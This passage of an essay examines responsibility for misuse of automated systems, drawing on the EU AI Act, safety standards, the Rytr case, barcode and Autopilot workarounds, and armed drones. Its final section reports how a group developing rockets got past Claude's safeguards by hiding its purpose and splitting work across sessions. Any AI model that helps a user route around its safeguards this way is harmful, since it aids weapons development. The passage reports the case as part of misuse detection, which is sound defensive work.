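Purpose matters because the same technology can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) gives the example of a slightly inaccurate program that scores students' writing. Its errors do little damage on ungraded homework, but in a national exam they can cause a student to lose a university place. Similarly, a cleaning robot in a park has to handle far more kinds of weather and ground than one in a flat.

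The AI Act is based on similar reasoning. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those meant for marking exams, screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The provider of such a system has to analyse its risks, including those of foreseeable misuse, then test and document the system and write instructions for its use. The deployer has to follow the instructions, keep logs and arrange human oversight.

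Makers therefore have some power over their own duties, because they write the description. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, slightly increased that power. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger. The robotics firm would still gain little by describing its obstacle detection as a way of keeping deliveries on time, because the definition of a safety component also covers any part whose failure endangers people. The Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for comment until June 2026, make providers responsible for stating a clear and unambiguous purpose, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

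### What engineers mean by misuse

ISO 12100, the international standard on machinery safety, defines intended use as use in line with the instructions. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The standard's examples include a reflex when something goes wrong, a lapse of concentration, taking the easiest way to do a job, and pressure to keep a machine running. Because the test is what people are likely to do, forbidding a misuse in the manual doesn't make it unforeseeable.

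The AI Act's definition is similar but also covers foreseeable interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Suppose two companies' delivery robots meet on a narrow pavement, and each keeps backing up to let the other pass while a wheelchair user waits in the road. Nobody has behaved badly, but a maker could have predicted that its robot would meet others.

Makers of automated vehicles describe conditions of use more precisely. SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5 and uses the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as types of road, places, weather and times of day. One system's domain might be dry motorways in daylight at up to 60 kilometres an hour. At Level 2, the driver must supervise constantly and notice when the car is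 leaving its domain. A Level 3 system must detect this itself and signal a human to take over, while a Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop without human help. A Level 5 system is not limited to a particular domain and can drive wherever a competent human could.

An operational design domain covers only part of a system's intended use. Someone can misuse a robot within its domain by having it carry stolen goods, and a sudden shower can put a car outside its domain even though no one has misused it.

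ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A camera that is working perfectly may still fail to distinguish a white lorry from bright sky. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone has identified them. They redesign the system to deal with known hazards and test it widely to find unknown ones. The analysis also covers misuse. A driver can cause a hazard directly, by switching on a motorway system in a city street, or indirectly, by falling asleep while supervising, so that nobody is ready to take over. To find such cases, analysts consider how a person might misunderstand the system, misjudge the situation or do the wrong thing.

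The standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, calling them feature abuse. That boundary is hard to apply. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand is acting deliberately, but once drivers have shared the trick online, the carmaker can hardly claim it was unforeseeable.

### Design before guards, guards before warnings

ISO 12100 sets a fixed order for dealing with a hazard. Engineers should first remove it through the design if they can, then put guards or protective devices around whatever danger remains, and warn people only about what is left after that. The order reflects how much each remedy depends on human behaviour. A slow, light robot with a soft front is unlikely to break anyone's wrist, whatever its operator does. An obstacle sensor works only while nobody tampers with it, and a warning works only if somebody reads it,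 remembers it and has time to obey. The AI Act has a similar order for high-risk systems.

This weakens one of the robotics firm's likely defences. Even if the technician changed the obstacle setting against the manual's instructions, the firm should not have relied on the manual if it could cheaply have locked the setting. The firm could also have taught the robots to recognise drifting plastic bags, which would have improved safety as well as convenience by giving the technician less reason to change the setting.

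### When an operator takes on the maker's duties

An operator can change a system so much that the law treats it as the maker. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the AI Act's rule. A deployer, importer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
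- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of some other system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in its initial assessment of the system, and if it either affects compliance with the Act's safety requirements or changes the system's purpose. A robot that keeps learning within limits its maker planned and assessed would therefore remain the maker's responsibility.

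After any of these changes, the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Under the wording of July 2026, this includes handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

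CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes how an employer could accidentally become a provider. If Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, and someone at a company screens CVs with it anyway, the company has changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, says the rule could be a "massive time bomb" for companies that don't realise they have done this.

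It seems fair that the employer should be responsible for this choice. However, it would then owe the duties of a provider for a system it did not build and can't inspect, and Microsoft, having prohibited the use, would not have to help. Few employers could meet those duties, so in practice the rule would mostly require them to stop. It would also encourage every maker of general-purpose software to add a standard prohibition.

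Under the Commission's guidelines, only some modifications to the AI models on which such assistants run make the company responsible a new provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that when a company trains a model further, but not enough to become its provider, neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that the changes comply. The model's documentation could then go out of date, with no one obliged to correct it.

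None of the duties in Article 25 applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems, the requirements those systems must meet, and the duties of providers and deployers. The original starting date for most of them was 2 August 2026. They now start at different times for two groups of systems:

| Systems | Examples | New starting date |
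|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use (Annex III) | Screening job applicants, marking exams | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because they are, or are safety components of, regulated products (Annex I) | AI in lifts or medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A type of system already on the market by its deadline can generally stay there without meeting the new duties, unless its design changes significantly. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

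Different rules will probably apply to the delivery robot because it is a machine. The Omnibus removes AI in machinery from most of the Act, including Article 25, and requires the Commission to add equivalent safety requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation by August 2028. Under that regulation, most of which applies from January 2027, anyone who makes a change the manufacturer did not plan takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change increases the danger enough to require new protective measures.

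### Four uses of the delivery robot

Suppose first that the grocery company follows the instructions. It maintains the robot, trains its supervisors and gives each of them no more than ten robots to watch. On a dry afternoon, the robot runs into the kneeling man. The robotics firm bears the most responsibility, since people kneel, crouch and fall on pavements every day and its hazard analysis should have included them. It should provide a correction to everyone who bought the same model. The grocery company should report the accident and keep its robots off the street until it knows they are safe. The supervisor is only responsible for paying as much attention as a person can give to ten robots.

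If a manager at a grocery company sends its delivery robots out on a frosty morning despite the manufacturer's temperature limit, and one slides into a pedestrian, the company is responsible for breaking the instructions. But the manufacturer could easily have predicted this misuse, because people order more groceries when they don't want to go out. It could have fitted a thermometer and programmed the robots not to leave when it was too cold. If it only printed a warning, both businesses have failed in their duties. The misuse may give the manufacturer a defence in court, though often only a partial one.

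Suppose an employee uses a parked robot as an anchor for a rope while hoisting a freezer to an upstairs window. An order comes in, the robot drives off, and the freezer falls on someone. The robot's maker had no duty to design for this use, so the employee and the grocery company are responsible. The maker would be responsible, though, if the robot had moved because of a fault that could have hurt someone even without the rope. If several customers reported doing the same thing, the misuse would become foreseeable, and the maker would have to consider it in the next version.

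The technician's adjustment is harder to classify. If the firm supplied a sensitivity control and tested its whole range, the technician used the robot as the firm had planned, and the firm should answer for a setting that misses a kneeling man. If the technician broke through a lock, the grocery company changed the product and should have tested the robot again before sending it out. It may also have taken on the manufacturer's duties if the change was large enough. The firm might still be responsible for not making this misuse more difficult, since people often disable safety devices that interrupt their work.

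### Off-label medicine

Medical regulators have long dealt with products that people use for purposes their makers did not claim. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for the uses on its label. The manufacturer needs evidence for each of those uses and risks prosecution if it promotes others. In 2009, Pfizer agreed to pay 2.3 billion dollars to settle a case partly about its promotion of the painkiller Bextra for unapproved uses. But doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a use not on its label (off-label) if they judge that it will help a patient.

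Under a rule the FDA adopted in 2021, a company's knowledge that doctors prescribe its product off-label is not enough by itself to show that the company intends that use. To judge intent, regulators look at what the company claims and does.

This freedom lets doctors treat children and people with rare diseases, for whom there may be no approved drug. It also allows a lot of poorly supported treatment. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21 per cent of the use of 160 sampled drugs in 2001 was off-label, and that about three quarters of this use had little or no scientific support.

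A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label does not take on the manufacturer's duties, whereas the employer who screens CVs with Copilot would take on a provider's duties. This is partly because doctors have years of relevant training, owe a duty to each patient and can lose their licence, and because the patient can refuse. An employer needs no licence to run a CV filter, and an applicant may not know that it exists. The medical approach therefore suits operators who are competent to judge a new use and accountable to someone for that judgement. It suits the grocery company much less, because its robots endanger people who never agreed to take part.

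### General-purpose tools and the Rytr case

Makers of general-purpose tools can't rely on a label in the same way. A word processor or an AI model has too many uses for its maker to list, and often the ability that makes it useful also makes it dangerous. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, took up this problem in a case against Rytr, the seller of an AI writing assistant.

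Rytr, a writing program, could generate 43 kinds of text, including emails, story plots and, from April 2021, "Testimonial & Review". To get a review, a customer entered a few words and chose a tone. According to the FTC's *Complaint* of September 2024, the reviews often contained made-up details. When one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the resulting review was in the voice of a delighted owner whose dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Subscribers who paid 29 dollars a month could generate unlimited reviews. Twenty-four of them had generated more than 10,000 each, and one had generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in one month.

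The FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive, not of deceiving anyone itself. It also argued that offering the review-writing feature was an unfair practice because the feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews. Rytr settled, and the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes a proposed 20-year order that would bar the company from selling any service dedicated to or advertised as writing customer reviews.

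Two of the five commissioners dissented. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) accepted that the law forbids products with no reasonable use except deception. In older cases, the FTC had pursued makers of punch boards for illegal lotteries and sellers of mislabelled art. But someone could use Rytr's feature to draft an honest review and correct the mistakes. If a possible unlawful use were enough to make a product illegal, he argued, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be breaking the law too.

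Ferguson therefore argued that the maker of a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it unlawfully. One precedent involved a clockmaker that licensed its famous name to another business and did nothing, even though it knew the business was using the name to deceive buyers. He drew a similar principle from copyright law. In 1984 the Supreme Court declined to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders that people could use to copy television programmes, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held that Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, could be liable because it had encouraged people to infringe copyright.

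Commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected that the FTC had not shown that anyone had posted any of the reviews. She also thought that even an inaccurate draft could be useful. For example, a dog owner who read the line about shedding might remember that the shampoo had made it worse and say so in the review.

Consumer Reports (2024), a non-profit product tester, supported the order, arguing that companies should take cost-effective steps against abuse they can predict, especially if a product's design makes abuse likely. The FTC had already won a case against Qchex, which let customers create cheques on any bank account without adequately verifying that the account was theirs. Consumer Reports stressed that this duty was not strict liability, since a company would not have to prevent every fraud or spend without limit.

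The FTC withdrew the order on 22 December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). Ferguson was by then its chairman, and President Trump had told the agency in his AI Action Plan to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which the supplier of a tool may be liable: it supplies deceptive marketing material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC found that its own complaint had shown none of these. The vote was 2–0, and no court had ruled on either position. The FTC said it would continue to pursue people who use AI to break the law.

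The two sides were partly judging different products. Rytr's writing service as a whole clearly had lawful uses, and its review feature had some, although nobody produced figures on how many customers used it to write honest reviews. It is much harder to think of a lawful reason for one subscriber to generate 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month. Even if each request produced three versions, that is more than 400 requests a day.

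Ferguson was right that the possibility of fraud does not make a tool unlawful, and the ban also covered customers who wanted help with an honest review. But the withdrawal order dismisses the usage records too quickly. Although they may not prove that anyone posted the reviews, they gave Rytr good reason to ask what its heaviest users were doing. A rule that makes liability depend on knowledge may also reward a maker for not checking how its tool is used. Limiting the volume of reviews and checking unusual accounts would have met Consumer Reports' standard at little cost, without banning the feature.

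The comparison with pencils also becomes weaker as a tool does more of the work. A person who writes a fake review in pencil has to make up details such as the shinier coat, while Rytr's program supplied that detail unasked. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents and would shift more liability from users to developers as users lose control over how the agent does a task. This makes sense for mistakes in carrying out a task but fits deliberate fraud less well, because a customer who asks for a thousand fake reviews has chosen the purpose, however little they write.

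The European Union has taken an approach closer to Consumer Reports' for one kind of harm. A new ban in the AI Act applies from 2 December 2026 to systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, a maker can break the ban without intending such material if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards must take account of foreseeable attempts to get round them, but the maker may still develop a model that is technically capable of producing the material. An operator breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of producing it, so accidental output doesn't count.

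Under a test like this, Rytr's regulator would not have needed to show that Rytr knew about any particular fraud, because made-up details were a foreseeable and reproducible result of the feature, and Rytr set no limit on how many reviews subscribers on its unlimited plan could generate. But the test is easier to apply to images than to reviews. A filter can often recognise a forbidden image from the image itself, whereas whether a paragraph about dog shampoo is true can depend on which customer posts it.

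## How well-meaning operators stretch systems beyond their design

The technician who made the delivery robots' sensors less sensitive meant no harm. The robots were stopping for plastic bags and delivering groceries late, and the new setting got them moving again. Much misuse starts this way, with someone trying to get a job done. A fair judgment of it depends on how the person came to depart from the design and who gave them a reason to.

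### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation*, a much-cited 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, defines four terms that help to sort the cases. Use is a person's own choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is relying on it too little. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function, or bring automation into a workplace, without due regard for its effect on the people who have to work with it.

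An employee who looks at the robots only when one of them beeps is misusing them, and one who mutes the beep after too many false alarms has gone from misuse to disuse. It is abuse if the grocery company gave each supervisor ten robots because ten fitted on the screen. The supervisor is then left with whatever the robots can't do, whether or not a person can do it well. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so a supervisor's bad habits may have started with a manager's decision.

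Misuse here means relying on a system too much, whereas in safety standards it means any use the designer did not intend. A driver who switches on a driver-assistance system exactly where the manual allows it, and then stops watching the road, is relying on it too much. Reliance becomes excessive when checking the machine would prevent enough harm to justify the time and effort. The control-room operators at the Israeli cheese factory were right to obey nearly every alert, because the sensors were far more accurate than the operators.

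### Why people watch reliable machines badly

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a blank dial and responded whenever it made a double jump. After the first half hour they missed more of them. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it affects even people who are trying hard.

Supervising machines becomes harder as the machines improve. Suppose each delivery robot needs a human to stop it once in 2,000 hours. A supervisor with ten robots will then have to act about once every 200 hours, or once in five working weeks. If the maker improves the robots tenfold, the supervisor will have to act about once a year. Nearly every check of the screen will show nothing wrong, and the supervisor will have had almost no practice when a robot does need to be stopped. In a 1993 flight-simulation experiment, Parasuraman,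 Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people caught far fewer failures of an automated system when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

People can also look at the right screen and still not know what is happening. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, after the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose. The navigation unit then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, the autopilot steered by those estimates, and the officers did not notice for more than a day. They plotted the ship's position regularly, but from the same faulty source. They had lost what researchers call situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next.

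Telling a supervisor to pay attention therefore achieves little. An employer who relies mainly on that instruction needs supervisors who can follow it, and such people are hard to hire.

### Errors and violations

The psychologist James Reason distinguished errors from violations. In an error, things don't go as the person intended. A supervisor may press the wrong robot's button, forget to press the right one, or follow a plan that was wrong from the start. In a violation, the person knowingly breaks a rule or departs from an expected way of working, usually without meaning harm.

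In a 1990 survey of 520 British drivers, Reason and his colleagues found that older drivers reported fewer violations than younger ones but not fewer errors, and that men reported more violations than women. So errors and violations need different remedies. Clearer buttons reduce errors, but they don't stop a technician who understands the setting and changes it because the robots are late. Preventing that violation requires someone to address the delays.

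Reason also separated violations by motive. Some are routine shortcuts, some relieve boredom, and some are necessary because nobody can do the job while following the rule. The people who commit violations are hardest to blame for the necessary ones.

### How work drifts toward the edge

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) explains why violations accumulate even where everyone is competent. He pictures the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. The company fails financially beyond the first, the staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push the work away from financial failure, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work toward the safety edge. People learn which short cuts work through day-to-day variations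 in how they do the job, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules.

Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection. This makes the movement hard to see, because when one layer weakens, the others still prevent accidents. Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot's sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the supervisor fails to catch one in ten of those misses. If the two fail independently, the robot hits one pedestrian in 10,000. The technician, counting on the supervisor, chooses a new setting that makes the sensor miss one in 100, which multiplies the risk by ten. Meanwhile a manager, counting on the sensor, gives each supervisor more robots to watch. Supervisors now fail to catch half of the misses, which alone would multiply the risk by five. Together the two changes produce one collision for every 200 pedestrians, fifty times the original rate.

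Rasmussen found this pattern in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, in which a ferry sailed from Zeebrugge with its doors open. He traced the disaster to separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbours, the cargo, passenger numbers and the timetable. The people who made these decisions were mostly trying to save money or time in their own departments, and none of them could see the whole system.

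He also argues that nobody follows written rules to the letter, because whoever wrote them could not foresee every situation or every task competing for a worker's time. This is why public employees can strike by working to rule. After an accident, investigators can easily find somebody who broke a rule by following established practice. Breaking a rule is weak evidence of fault if everyone else was breaking it too and the work depended on it.

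Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins solve the problem, since people tend to use them up. Safety campaigns help only while somebody keeps up the pressure. He prefers to make the limits of safe operation visible and let people practise near them. The robotics firm could make these limits visible by having the settings screen show the smallest obstacle a robot would still detect.

Rasmussen's model is persuasive but hard to test, because people often learn where the limit of safe operation was only after they have crossed it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns the model into a computer simulation that reproduces the drift he described. The simulation shows that his ideas are consistent with each other, but real workplaces could still behave differently. Commercial aviation became much safer over decades of fierce price competition, so cost pressure doesn't always reduce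 safety.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. An airborne radar aircraft controlled the fighters and was also responsible for tracking friendly flights. The pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Mi-24s, according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*.

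Snook's *Friendly Fire* attributes the accident to "practical drift", the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. Written orders required fighters to search the zone before other aircraft entered it, but the helicopters regularly went in earlier. The helicopter crews also transmitted an identification code meant for flights outside the zone, and they used a different radio frequency from the fighters. This caused no harm for years because the two services seldom needed to coordinate. When they did need to, on the day of the accident, the fighter pilots assumed that everyone else was following the written plan. Their electronic identification equipment could not reveal the mistake because it depended on the helicopters sending the right code.

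Snook writes that no culprit had emerged after nearly two years of investigation. The only person court-martialed, an officer on the radar aircraft, was acquitted.

In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey examine the same accident as a failure to control safety at each level of the organisation. This places more responsibility on the commanders. The crews can hardly have noticed a mismatch between two services' habits, but whoever was in charge of both services was responsible for comparing their codes and frequencies. Drift explains how a dangerous practice became normal, but it doesn't excuse the people whose job was to look for it.

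### Nurses and barcodes

Hospitals offer better evidence than a single accident can. Many use barcode systems to prevent nurses from giving the wrong medicine. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging, and the computer warns of any mismatch with the doctor's order.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how five American hospitals used these barcode systems between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and joined one hospital's formal analysis of what could go wrong. They examined a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals, covering about 308,000 doses. They found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3 per cent of the doses and 4.2 per cent of the patients they charted.

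Some nurses stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, carts and clipboards, or wore them on their sleeves. The computer accepted these copies even if nobody had checked who was in the bed. Others carried several patients' medicines at once, or scanned one packet twice instead of scanning both packets, which might have held different doses.

The causes reflect less badly on staff than the behaviour does. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, and batteries died. Some carts were too big for patients' rooms and stayed in the corridor, so a nurse at the bedside could not see the warning that this was the wrong patient. The pharmacy sent a 10-milligram tablet for a 20-milligram order. Some barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by labels reminding staff to scan them.

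Koppel and colleagues found no malice, but they did not study how many patients came to harm. The number of overrides also isn't the number of workarounds, because a nurse who scans a barcode on a doorframe works around the system without overriding it. The logs make it hard to tell bad equipment from bad habits, because for more than three quarters of the medicine overrides, the only reason logged was that something would not scan.

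The systems still did some good. In a later year at the four hospitals, nurses apparently changed what they were about to do after 23,828 mismatch warnings. But *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review, finds that poor fit with clinical routines can still easily undermine the benefits.

### Drivers and attention reminders

A driver using partial automation (Level 2 on SAE's scale) is both an operator and a supervisor. Because sensors can't detect what a driver is thinking, many cars check for hands on the wheel and issue a reminder when they find none.

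For *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent Tesla Model 3 cars to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each had about an hour and a half of training and then drove the car for a month. The cars' version of Tesla's Autopilot monitored attention only by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing light, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

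The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reports that first reminders became 26 per cent more frequent per mile from the first week to the fourth, while warnings that escalated became 64 per cent less frequent. Drivers had learned how long they could look away and how to stop the warnings with a nudge of the steering wheel. Around the reminders, they spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things.

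About half the warnings went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough. The system required turning force, and drivers learned to supply it. The sample was small, one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and the study did not measure crashes. It does show that a safeguard can change behaviour quickly without producing the behaviour its designers wanted.

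The institute's other study is less clear than its publicity suggests. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) filmed 29 people who each drove a Volvo with the Pilot Assist system for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the drivers fell into three groups. The table gives the share of motorway driving time they spent on distractions that occupied their eyes and hands, such as phones, food and grooming.

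| Group | Weeks 1–2, no automation | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, no automation | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist in weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

IIHS reported that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In the first two weeks, groups A and B were distracted less often. The last column shows that their sharp later rise is based on only about an hour of driving in one group and 36 minutes in the other. Group C provides much more data, and its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. The researchers had recruited these drivers for their motorway mileage, and their training had stressed the benefits of the system, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limits.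 Nobody can separate these influences with 29 drivers, but the difference in training is relevant to anyone who writes sales material.

### Autopilot and the recall of 2023

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, has linked the same behaviour to deaths. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. It also faulted Tesla for a design that let the driver disengage for long periods, and said that the force a driver applies to the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention. It reached similar conclusions about a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which the driver had probably been playing a game on his phone. Some other drivers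 have deliberately defeated the monitoring.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, can press carmakers to fix their cars. After an NHTSA investigation and two months of meetings with the agency, Tesla filed a recall for about two million cars on 12 December 2023, conceding that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The recall provided a software update with stronger controls and warnings. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

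Four months later the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. It had identified 20 relevant crashes since the recall, and its first tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Part of the remedy also worked only if owners opted in, and they could easily reverse it. By January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 per cent. That completion rate is excellent for a recall, but it doesn't show whether drivers now watch the road. Tesla has since taken a more direct approach in China, where Hilotin (2026), in *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs*, reported in August that the company was recalling those cars to add in-cabin driver monitoring, which some regulators now require in new cars.

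The American recall treated the drivers' misuse as a defect in the car, but the drivers were still at fault. A man who plays a game while driving at motorway speed is reckless, and a company that could predict this and let it happen has also failed. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about another fatal crash, the jury found both the driver and the company at fault.

### The case for workarounds

There is a good argument that drift and workarounds, described so far as decay, often keep a badly designed system running. A nurse whose scanner battery has died can wait for a new one or give an urgent medicine without scanning. A nurse who wakes a sick patient at three in the morning to reach a wristband is following the rule, but may not be helping the patient. Koppel and colleagues accept that a workaround may be beneficial, neutral or dangerous. They recommend coaching staff rather than punishing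 them, and think that following the policy should nearly always be easier than working around it.

Punishing nurses for overriding the system can also destroy useful information. A nurse who overrides it has to enter a reason, and if enough nurses report flat batteries, someone will look into the batteries. One of the hospital groups replaced the batteries in all its machines, and the makers changed hardware and software in response to some of the findings. If managers start disciplining nurses for overrides, the safest way for a nurse to avoid punishment is to scan a spare barcode on the doorframe. The log will then look perfect, but the original problem will go unrecorded and nurses will have adopted a more dangerous habit.

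This argument has limits, because a workaround helps the person who uses it but leaves the fault for the next person on duty. People who improvise also often can't tell which other protections have already gone, as the two services over Iraq could not. Improvisation is most valuable when someone hears about it and fixes the cause.

### Who should answer for a workaround

Investigators should first establish whether the person could have followed the procedure and still done the job. If the wristband is illegible and the spare scanner is broken, the workaround counts against the hospital, as the operator. If a cart doesn't fit into the rooms, that may count against its maker, or against a hospital that bought it without checking that it would fit. Reason recommended a substitution test for such cases: would other people with the same training, in the same position, probably have done the same?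 If so, disciplining this person will change little.

The test is too generous on its own, because common behaviour can still be wrong. Many drivers check their phones, but unlike the nurse with the broken scanner, they can easily comply by watching the road, and they put strangers at risk for their own convenience. Their misuse should count against them. It also counts against the carmaker, because misuse this common is foreseeable.

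Responsibility depends partly on what staff and managers knew. If a nurse doesn't know that the corridor cart shows the wrong-patient warning, she hasn't chosen to ignore it, and the fault lies with whoever arranged the training. A ward manager who walks past a row of spare barcodes every morning has accepted their use. The hospital shouldn't benefit from faster rounds for a year and then invoke its policy only when a patient gets the wrong drug. Hiding a workaround shifts responsibility toward the individual, unless people hid it because the last person to report one got into trouble.

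If the technician told a manager about the plastic bags and was told only that deliveries were late, much of the blame belongs to the grocery company. But the technician knew that the same sensor detects people, and an hour of testing with a dummy on the pavement would have shown what the new setting missed.

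## How people turn autonomous systems to harmful ends on purpose

Some people want to cause harm, or want a profit and don't mind who gets hurt, unlike the technician who adjusted the delivery robots so that groceries would arrive on time. They can give a system a harmful task it can already do, such as carrying stolen phones across town. They can alter it, for example by disabling a robot's brakes and sending it at a crowd. Or they can set a vague goal and avoid learning how the system meets it. A manager might set the fleet software to halve late deliveries and ask not to see near-miss reports.

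When someone gives an autonomous system a harmful task or deliberately alters it, their purpose is usually plain once investigators find them. If the person instead gave the system a vague goal, investigators may know who it was from the start and still be unable to show what they intended.

### Armed civilian drones

A small camera drone can hold its position in the wind and fly home by itself if it loses contact with its pilot. These features help farmers and film crews, but they also help armed groups. A soldier can give the drone a harmful task without modifying it, such as finding targets for artillery, while other users also alter it to carry explosives.

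The Islamic State group (ISIS) used small drones as weapons in Iraq. In October 2016 one exploded while Kurdish fighters were examining it, killing two of them, and during the battle for Mosul the group dropped bombs from shop-bought drones. In August 2018 two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas where President Nicolás Maduro was speaking. The Venezuelan government said that seven soldiers were injured and that the drones were a model sold for professional filming. Both armies in Ukraine have used consumer drones in large numbers since 2022. Some of that use is lawful in war, so using a drone in a way its maker didn't intend isn't always wrong.

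The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, programmed them in 2017 not to fly over parts of Iraq and Syria. In April 2022 it suspended business in Russia and Ukraine, but both countries' armies kept buying its drones through other sellers. A drone maker has little contact with its product after the sale. Investigators often learn of the misuse only from wreckage or the attack itself, and a register of owners doesn't help them much if the attacker never registered.

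### What AI companies have found

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can more easily notice misuse, because every request passes through those servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) points out that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally learned about weapons programmes by examining recovered hardware. An AI company may be able to spot a weapons programme while the programme's engineers are still writing the software.

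In one case, a group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket and longer-range missiles. The group used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers and gave each a job, such as writing code or checking it. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests, but the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic's investigators found the group while looking into suspected weapons development.

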